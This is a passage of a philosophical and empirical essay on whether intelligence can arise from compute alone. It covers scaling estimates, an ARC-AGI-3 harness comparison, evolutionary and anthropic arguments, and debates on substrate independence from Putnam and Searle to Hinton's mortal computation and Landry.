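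More compute helps when developers keep the method the same. Ho and colleagues find that within a family of models, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. By their central estimate, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the capability score. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and a trend line through Meta's Llama 3 models predicted its results well or slightly underestimated them. GPT-4.5 is also 0.49 above GPT-4 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, which fits their estimate. However, Josh You, an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

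Researchers also estimate how quickly the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. For each level, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) draws a line through the models that reached it with the least compute so far. The resulting estimate depends heavily on the method used to combine these lines.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in training compute | Range |
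|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, median of the lines | 16-fold | |
| MIRI, weighted average of the lines | 60-fold | |
| MIRI, expectation for the following year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, its author's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Trend lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve about 244 million times in a year. But even the slower estimates imply that models trained with equal compute can perform very differently. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

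Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better data. Developers now filter web pages carefully and add text written by other models. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. That 3 per cent doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

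Compute may also be responsible for gains that look like better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so someone with a small computer would see only part of it. Most of the other changes the team tested each saved less than half the compute, at any scale.

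Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of this comes from the Transformer and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text, two changes whose benefits grow with compute. This part of the argument is shaky because their experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ operations and they extend the trend to 10²³.

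We can't separate these causes using records of released models, because the compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year while methods and data also improved. As Epoch AI notes, such records don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had made GPT-4 ten times bigger with the techniques of the time. Finding out would require training models that differ in only one respect, as Gundlach and colleagues did on a small scale. Doing this with the largest models would be very expensive.

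### One model, two ways of keeping notes

A model's score can also change a great deal after training has finished. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games where the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports results from September 2026 for the same model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each turn of the game to the model and sends the model's moves back.

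In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
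| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The model's weights are the same throughout. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The better results did not need more computing. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens. A player who forgets why they tried a move has to work it out again, which wastes effort and invites mistakes.

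ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between companies because every model gets the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter result measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) begins with the company's puzzlement at an earlier model's low scores. Those scores gave OpenAI a reason to look for such features, so in this case the benchmark helped people choose the software around the model.

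### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton makes the best-known case for compute in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, where he writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which always helps at first but later stops producing gains. In his view, the breakthrough comes from search and learning, two general methods that can use more computation.

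His first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions. This dismayed many researchers, who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

The scaling hypothesis, which applies a similar idea to neural networks, is that a simple method trained at ever larger scale will develop general abilities without anyone designing each one. Language models provide a good deal of support for it. One network trained mainly to predict text can translate, summarise and explain jokes, though nobody wrote a separate program for each task.

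Search and learning both presuppose an objective. A chess program searches for positions that lead to checkmate, and it scores the ones it can't follow to the end. If every position had the same score, searching deeper wouldn't help it choose a move. If the scores were reversed, a faster program would lose more reliably. Learning similarly needs a loss or a reward. Sutton compares relying on human knowledge with relying on compute to reach a given goal, so his examples can't show what compute does without a goal.

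With a suitable objective, compute can replace much of the understanding that a designer would otherwise need. A supporter of scaling could call the objective the easy part, since "predict the next token" takes a few lines of code while the computers cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This counts against Deutsch's view that progress has to wait until someone understands how minds create explanations. But a short line of code can still be essential, as the reversed training run shows. The objective also works only because the data is full of patterns worth learning. A method that is general across such data still has no advantage on patternless problems, as the no-free-lunch theorems prove.

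Some training objectives are useful only with enough compute, because an objective can select only among abilities that the network is large enough to support. For example, Epoch AI suggests that training for step-by-step reasoning would probably have been wasted on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

### Evolution on a single planet

Biological evolution is the strongest example supporting the view that intelligence can emerge on its own. It eventually produced people who can prove theorems, without a designer to set a loss function, whereas evolving programs have so far only copied themselves and done a little arithmetic. But evolution had natural selection throughout and an enormous number of trials.

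Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would cost to repeat the process on a computer. They count about 10²⁵ neurons in all the animals alive at one time, about a tenth of them in insects. Suppose each takes 1,000 operations to simulate for a second, and the computer has to fit a billion years into one. It would need

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second.

Their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The low end looks too low, because even the crudest neurons they describe would need about 10³⁴. A leading supercomputer reaches about 10¹⁸.

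Engineers might need far less compute than evolution used, because natural selection favours other traits besides intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Bigger brains also use more energy and may take longer to mature, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. An engineer could avoid much of this waste and set steadily harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 25 would bring 10³⁷ down to 10¹², which a laptop can handle, but a reduction of 5 would leave the task hopeless.

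Running a brain takes much less computation than the selection that produced it, just as running a trained network takes much less than training it. ARC Prize calculates that a brain, at 20 watts, uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session of its games.

The estimate also assumes that one Earth is enough for evolution to produce intelligence. Evolution's success here doesn't show how likely it was, because nobody would be around to notice if it had failed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every evolved civilisation will find that its own planet produced intelligence, even if only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever does.

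Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people (heads) or a thousand people (tails) wake up in numbered rooms, and you wake up in room 7. Philosophers disagree about what you can infer from this.

- The *self-sampling assumption* tells you to reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Being in one of the first ten rooms is certain after heads but has only a 1 per cent chance after tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely.
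- The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people in them. This makes tails a hundred times more likely before you look at the room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

If you compare yourself with all evolved intelligent beings, then under the first assumption our existence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because every such being lives on a planet where it did evolve. If you add the second assumption, our existence becomes overwhelming evidence of easy evolution, which would produce many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts the second assumption should go on believing that intelligence evolves easily even if other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. Many people would see that as a reason to doubt the assumption.

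Other species offer evidence that depends less on this dispute, because we could exist without them. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, although their last common ancestor with humans, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Such cases suggest that learning and tool use are not extraordinarily hard to evolve once animals have simple nervous systems. But evolving a nervous system may itself have taken great luck, and the step from a crow's abilities to ours may also be hard.

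The timing of evolution is harder to interpret, because we can infer very little from the date of our arrival about how hard the steps to intelligence were. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that human intelligence depended on a few very unlikely "hard steps". *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) reports that his candidates included the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the brain. Suppose there are five such steps, each with an average waiting time of 100 billion years, and a planet stays habitable for 5.4 billion. Fewer than one planet in 200 million completes all five. On those that do, the steps are spread fairly evenly over the time available, and the last one comes after about 4.5 billion years on average. If each step took ten times as long, success would be about 100,000 times rarer, but the average date on the successful planets would hardly change.

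The early appearance of life doesn't settle the matter either. It may be a selection effect, since observers can exist only where life began early enough (*Earth as a Closed Life-Support System*, 2026). According to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), our late arrival is weak evidence that life rarely develops intelligence.

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there were no hard steps. In this model, the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and for some of the life forms that had to come before them, and each stage became possible only when the environment changed. For instance, animals that need plenty of oxygen couldn't evolve until the air and oceans contained enough of it. On this view, humans evolved late because the planet took a long time to become suitable,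 and similar planets might often produce intelligence.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* acknowledges this alternative, and another in which evolution passes through many slow but predictable stages. It still favours hard steps, partly because they give the simplest explanation of why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. That is an advantage, but civilisations might be common but short-lived or unable to travel between stars.

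All three models fit a single planet where intelligence appeared late. Finding life that began independently on another planet would be more informative, because our own existence doesn't depend on it.

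## Whether intelligence is independent of its substrate

As far as anyone knows, intelligence has evolved only in living cells, while engineers train AI systems on silicon chips. Substrate independence is the thesis that this difference in material doesn't matter. For intelligence, it combines three claims:

- The *behaviour claim*: a program behaves the same on any adequate machine, meaning one with enough memory and suitable sensors and controls.
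- The *equality claim*: the program is equally intelligent on all those machines.
- The *origins claim*: the substrate makes no difference to whether intelligence arises in the first place.

Suppose a chess program runs on a laptop, and someone builds a second computer out of brass wheels. The behaviour claim implies that the program will choose the same moves on the brass computer. The equality claim implies that it will play just as well there. The origins claim implies that a brass computer left to itself is as likely as a laptop to end up with a chess program.

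Rejecting the emergence claim weakens only the origins claim. If a blank computer stays blank forever, that is no evidence that a superintelligent program would behave differently or be less intelligent on a computer made of brass. But if every universal machine eventually became intelligent, the substrate couldn't affect whether intelligence arises. Without that guarantee, we have to look at what happens in different media. In the experiments with random programs, for example, self-replicators arose easily in one version of Forth but not in SUBLEQ.

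These experiments show that the rules of a medium matter, but a programming language isn't a material. The same Forth programs would develop in the same way on a computer made of brass wheels, only more slowly, and a SUBLEQ machine could emulate them. The material matters too if it affects which rules the medium follows or how many steps it completes before it wears out.

### Does a rock run every program?

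The behaviour claim assumes that there is a fact about which program an object is running. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that the condition for running a program is far too easy to satisfy, because every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. If his argument worked for all programs, any rock would already be running a superintelligent program, and nobody would need to build a computer to run one.

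Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument. It concerns finite automata, which are machines that jump between a limited number of states. Take one that receives no input and simply alternates between states A and B:

1. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so its exact physical state is never the same twice.
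2. Divide the period into seven minutes, and group together all the states the rock passes through in each minute.
3. Label the states from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the others "B".
4. The rock now goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does.

With different labels, the rock would go through the states of any other automaton that takes no input. Searle similarly argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the program.

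Chalmers replies that an object runs a program only if it would follow every one of the program's rules, whichever state it was in. Passing through the right states once isn't enough. A film of a chess game shows the moves in the right order, but it can't respond if you move a different piece. The rock's labels cover only what happened to it during those seven minutes. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state without a label. The automaton might also have a rule that leads from state C to state D, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

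This requirement isn't strict enough, as Chalmers admits. An object with a reliable clock and a dial meets it for every automaton without input. The clock provides a dependable sequence of states to label, and each new setting of the dial provides another sequence that can be labelled to satisfy rules that haven't come up yet. Automata with input are only slightly harder to fake. Suppose two machines print 0 whatever number you type. One does nothing else, and the other works out whether the number is prime before printing. If the simpler machine also has a dial and records everything you type, its states can be labelled so that it counts as the prime-tester.

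Chalmers's solution is to require that each part of the program's state correspond to a separate region of the object, and that the regions affect one another as the program specifies. In a computer, the state consists of many memory cells, and the program determines how each cell's next value depends on the others. If you changed only the cell that records the position of the black queen, a chess computer would evaluate different moves. A rock almost certainly has no set of regions that interact like the memory cells of a computer running WordStar.

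One kind of fake still passes this test. Every part could keep a full record of all the parts and all the inputs so far, and the labels could then be chosen to match these records to the program's states. But with three parts, the records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, so no real object could run a complex program this way. Chalmers would still like a definition that excludes such fakes in principle.

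Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as the program. That may be true, but a sequence of states isn't enough for intelligence. An intelligent system must also be able to answer questions that nobody happened to ask it. Examiners keep their questions secret because a candidate who knew them could pass by memorizing the answers.

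Searle concedes that a tighter definition would probably stop his wall from running every program. He thinks the deeper problem is that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1 or a 0. People assign them, so in his view a computation always depends on an observer. Schweizer also accepts this conclusion in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* and defends the simple kind of labelling that Putnam used.

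According to Chalmers, observers can choose which description of a system to use, but not whether it fits. Similarly, a map of Britain can show roads or rainfall, and either map can be wrong. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, is still concerned that one system may run several automata at once. This matters more for counting minds than for measuring intelligence, because if a computer runs a brilliant chess program and a hopeless one, we can score each program separately.

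### Who does the work, the waterfall or the labels?

Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) suggests a more practical test of the claim that a waterfall plays chess, which is to try using it to choose a move. You would have to turn the position on the board into a starting state of the water, let the water fall, and turn its final state into a move. Someone could label each final state with a good move, but they would have to work out all those moves first, so the chess would be done in writing the labels and not by the waterfall.

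Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that can consult a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that needs about the same time and memory. Nobody has proved this. He draws on complexity theory, where a translation between two problems is informative only if the translator is too weak to solve the problems by itself. Cotler and colleagues' limits on encoders and decoders serve the same purpose.

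The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* gives an even simpler case. By Putnam's logic, the list 1, 2, 3 and so on runs any program because we can match each step of the program to its number, even though the list only provides a way to number the steps.

Aaronson's test also seems to rule out the fake computers that pass Chalmers's. An object whose parts each record only what has happened so far fails, because anyone who wants an answer from it has to run the program on those records. The same is true of the machine that supposedly tests for primes. A laptop passes easily, because its user needs only a screen and a keyboard to get a chess move that would have taken far longer to work out by hand.

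So we have good reason to say that a laptop runs a chess program and a rock doesn't, and the claim about behaviour isn't empty. For anything that is a computation, that claim follows from the emulation theorem, given a suitable translator.

### The same answers by different means

The equality claim also assumes that intelligence is a matter of what a system does, so that two machines that do the same things are equally intelligent. But some people also care about how a system gets its answers. Aaronson discusses a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. For conversations of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, the table would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, too many to fit in the observable universe. If it did exist, a machine could pass Turing's imitation game just by looking up replies in it.

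Some critics of Searle have replied that a compact program that passed the same test would be different, because to be so small and fast it would have to contain something like concepts and an ability to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but is reluctant to decide whether only the compact program would have a mind.

The equality claim doesn't depend on the answer, because it is about one program on two machines, and a step-by-step emulation preserves the program's method as well as its output. If the table isn't intelligent on a laptop, it isn't intelligent on a brass machine either. The compact program reasons the same way on both machines, so if its reasoning makes it intelligent on one, it is also intelligent on the other.

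Searle would object that running a program is never enough to produce a mind, whatever the machine. In his Chinese Room argument, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following the steps of a program. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them. Chalmers replies that there are two systems, the person's brain and the marks on paper that the person updates, and that the second could have a mind. This dispute doesn't need settling if intelligence is defined by performance, because a room that gives better medical advice than any doctor is better at that task whether or not it understands the advice.

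### How much slowness matters

An emulator preserves a program's answers but not its speed. If each layer of emulation makes a program 1,000 times slower, a decision that takes one second without emulation takes about 17 minutes under one layer and more than 11 days under two.

| Layers of emulation | Time for the decision |
|---|---|
| None | 1 second |
| One | about 17 minutes |
| Two | about 11.6 days |
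| Three | about 32 years |

With two layers, the program could still play chess by post if the rules allowed two weeks for each move. Its moves would be just as good, but its half of a 40-move game would take about 15 months. It would be useless for driving, because a car moving at 20 metres a second would travel 20,000 kilometres before the program applied the brakes.

The delay matters only because events on the road don't slow down too. If the emulator slowed the car, the road and the pedestrians equally, as in Hutter's virtual world, the car would stop in time.

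Researchers disagree about whether speed is part of intelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that "speed alone does not bring increased intelligence", and that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Roman Yampolskiy, in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), points out that IQ tests have time limits, so a faster thinker would get a higher score. He adds that an Intel 286, a 1980s chip, is too slow to recognise live speech but could if it were made fast enough. He also says nobody has tested Walsh's claim about dogs by training one for thousands of years.

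Speed has different effects in these examples. With enough memory, a slow chip could run the same speech program on a recording and finish the next morning, so only the live task requires speed. But a system that learns gets more practice in the same time on a faster chip. After a year, the faster of two otherwise identical learners may know things the slower one doesn't, even if both then have unlimited time to answer. Extra practice doesn't help a system that can't learn the skill at all, which is presumably Walsh's view of the dog.

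We don't have to choose between the two views if we report both how well a system does with unlimited time and how long it takes. With unlimited time, the equality claim holds for every machine with enough memory, but a time limit restricts it to machines that are also fast enough and makes intelligence a property of the program and machine together. Bennett reached a similar conclusion in his criticism of computational dualism. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, notes that a Turing machine only moves from one state to the next and has no real-time clock. We therefore can't use the emulation theorem to determine whether a program will meet a deadline.

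A program that took 11.6 days to make each decision could be the best mathematician in history and still fail at conversation, emergency medicine and air traffic control. Running the same code on a faster computer would make it superintelligent.

### Jaeger: goals that nobody supplied

Jaeger, of the University of Vienna, argues that algorithms can imitate intelligence but will not have it as organisms do. He begins with the cell, which makes its own proteins and membranes. The membranes control what enters and leaves, which keeps the chemistry inside right for new proteins to fold. If one of these processes stops, the others soon fail. The cell therefore has a goal, staying alive, that nobody gave it.

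Jaeger thinks an algorithm gets its goals from people, even a goal as general as completing a piece of text. It also has nothing to lose, because its owner can delete it and reload it later without affecting how well it works. He concludes that an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else. He thinks current methods won't produce general intelligence, because he believes it includes setting one's own goals.

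He also argues that computers and organisms have opposite designs. Engineers keep programs separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, genes are a kind of code, but the machinery that reads them consists partly of proteins the cell made earlier by reading its genes. He therefore thinks "software" and "hardware" are only two aspects of the same process.

Functionalists, who think that mental states depend on their role in a system, not on what the system is made of, can accept all of this about cells. Jaeger grants that programs can simulate self-production, as von Neumann's cellular automata did, but he cites mathematical arguments by Robert Rosen and others that such a simulation must leave something out. However, the simulation needs to capture only what matters for intelligence. Unlike the rain in a simulated storm, a proof found by a simulated mathematician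 is real.

Functionalists can also distinguish a goal's origin from its effects. Imagine two identical cleaning robots that return to their chargers when their batteries are low. An engineer wrote this rule for one robot, while the other got it from a long process in which robots without the rule ran out of power and were eliminated. The robots behave the same in every situation, so the origin of the rule makes no difference to how well they solve problems. Jaeger could answer that neither robot has a goal of its own, because neither rebuilds itself. That may be a good account of agency in biology, but it doesn't limit what the robots can do.

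Part of Jaeger's argument does concern what machines can do. He thinks algorithms operate in a "small world" where every problem is well defined, whereas organisms have to work out for themselves which problems matter. He doubts that algorithms can cope with ambiguity or find a new way of looking at a situation. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against this, because the player has to discover the goal of each game. Jaeger could reply that the games' designers had already decided what counts as winning. That is true, but his objection would then be about who sets the goal rather than whether a machine can work it out.

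His account of cells is more relevant to the origins claim. A system that has to maintain itself has a basis for selection from the start, because versions that fail disappear. A computer running a weather model has no such basis. But living cells aren't the only medium that can provide one, since BFF had one on ordinary chips.

### Energy and the cost of leaving the brain behind

Paul Thagard's *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022) argues that real information processing depends on energy and energy depends on materials, so information processing depends on materials too. Thagard accepts that the argument isn't strictly deductive and claims only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases.

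Thagard's argument shows that intelligence needs *some* material, but not that it needs a *particular* one. Every kettle needs a source of heat, but it can be gas or electricity. To show that intelligence needs living tissue, Thagard would have to show that every other material uses too much energy. His evidence does suggest that the choice of hardware matters a great deal. For example, TrueNorth, an IBM chip modelled loosely on the brain, has a million artificial neurons and runs on 70 milliwatts.

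Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that brains are not *practically medium independent*. She uses this term for a system if a formal description of it is detailed enough to account for what the system does, and engineers can implement that description in a fundamentally different material at a feasible cost.

In her view, keeping a computation independent of its material is wasteful, because it means ignoring properties of the material that could do part of the computation. Brain cells use such properties all the time. They signal with chemicals as well as electricity, and the chemical signals depend on the exact shapes of molecules. Portability had no evolutionary benefit, so she thinks evolution favored the more efficient design. The forum post *Is the mind a program?* makes a similar argument, and says that brain-like computers,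 with a closer fit between hardware and software, can be 10,000 times more energy-efficient than ordinary processors.

Chirimuuta concludes that human-like artificial intelligence is unlikely without a breakthrough in bioengineering or in new kinds of computing. She reports that other philosophers disagree. Gualtiero Piccinini points to the success of artificial neural networks as models of vision, which suggests that the same computations can take place in other materials. Zoe Drayson argues that the properties of neurons affect how a brain computes, but that this doesn't mean only neurons can perform the same computation. Chirimuuta answers that nobody has shown that the brain implements a formal system, and that a useful model of the brain isn't proof that it does.

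Chirimuuta's argument is mainly about matching the brain's robustness, adaptability and efficiency together. An AI system that only has to match or exceed people's results can be less efficient, up to a point. A computer that needed a thousand times a brain's 20 watts would use 20 kilowatts, which costs a few dollars an hour. One that needed a trillion times as much would use 20 terawatts, about as much power as humanity uses now. Whether such a system is practical therefore depends on how much less efficient than a brain it is, which her general argument doesn't determine.

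Energy also bears on the claim about origins. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, so an animal with a bigger brain has to find more food. Thagard accepts the theory that cooking allowed human brains to grow by making food easier to digest. If that theory is right, the energy needs of neurons helped to determine when human intelligence evolved. In a medium whose neurons used less energy, it might have evolved sooner, all else being equal.

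According to the forum post *Questioning Computationalism*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that neurons compete for the energy they need, and that this struggle might be essential to intelligence. The post's first response is that programmers can simulate competition in software, as they have done for decades with genetic algorithms, which let candidate solutions compete and combine the best of them. This is a good reply if only the pattern of competition matters. A simulated neuron can lose its connections when it runs out of simulated food, even though the computer has plenty of power. Someone who thinks the detailed chemistry matters would want to simulate that too, which would take more computation but doesn't show that the simulation would fail.

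### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the idea of "mortal computation" in 2022. He calls an ordinary trained network immortal because, if its chip breaks, someone can load the same weights onto another chip. This works only if every chip carries out exactly the same operations, and that precision takes energy. Analogue chips could use much less energy by using electric currents to multiply and add, but no two analogue chips are quite the same.

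Suppose a setting of 50 makes one chip multiply a signal by 0.47 and another multiply it by 0.56. Training can adjust each chip's settings until its answers are right. But if someone copies the first chip's settings to the second, the second will multiply by the wrong amounts, and its answers may be useless. When the first chip breaks, the results of its training are lost, which is why Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal.

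The settings are only part of the chip's program. A full description also includes how that particular chip responds to each setting, and with it a digital computer could emulate the chip as closely as anyone wanted. The chip is therefore not a counterexample to the behaviour claim. Measuring all the responses would be difficult in practice, since a large network might have a trillion settings.

Hinton proposes getting round this by distilling what the old chip has learned into a new one, which passes on much of the skill but doesn't produce an exact copy. Mortal hardware also makes it harder for machines to learn from one another. A thousand digital copies of a network can each train on different data and then combine the changes to their weights, whereas a thousand analogue chips would have to use distillation. So a developer who gives up portability to save energy also loses the fastest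 way of sharing what a system has learned.

### Landry: hardware inside the world

Formal models such as AIXI separate the agent from its environment. Forrest Landry, a critic of AI development, points out that a real learning machine is part of the world it acts on, so its outputs can change its own hardware. For example, a program that manages a data centre might turn down the cooling to save electricity, and the heat might then corrupt the memory that holds the program.

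Landry draws a much stronger conclusion from this. He argues that no program can predict every effect of its actions on a world that includes it, so none can protect its code and goals from those effects forever. In his view, only goals that serve the needs of the hardware last.

A functionalist can reply that the behaviour claim is about a program that stays the same. If heat changes the program, a different one is running, and its behaviour may well be different. Engineers can also make such changes very rare. Suppose a computer stores three copies of every bit and regularly corrects them by majority vote. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong between checks, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong in about three checks in a trillion. Heat could damage all three copies at once, so the errors may not be independent. Landry is right that no protection is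 certain to last forever, but it may last as long as anyone needs the program.

His claim about goals requires more than unpredictability. Machines whose goals serve their hardware would have to outlast or outnumber the others faster than their owners could repair or replace them. This could happen among machines that build their own successors without supervision. In a data centre where engineers restore the original program every night, the engineers would determine which programs survive.
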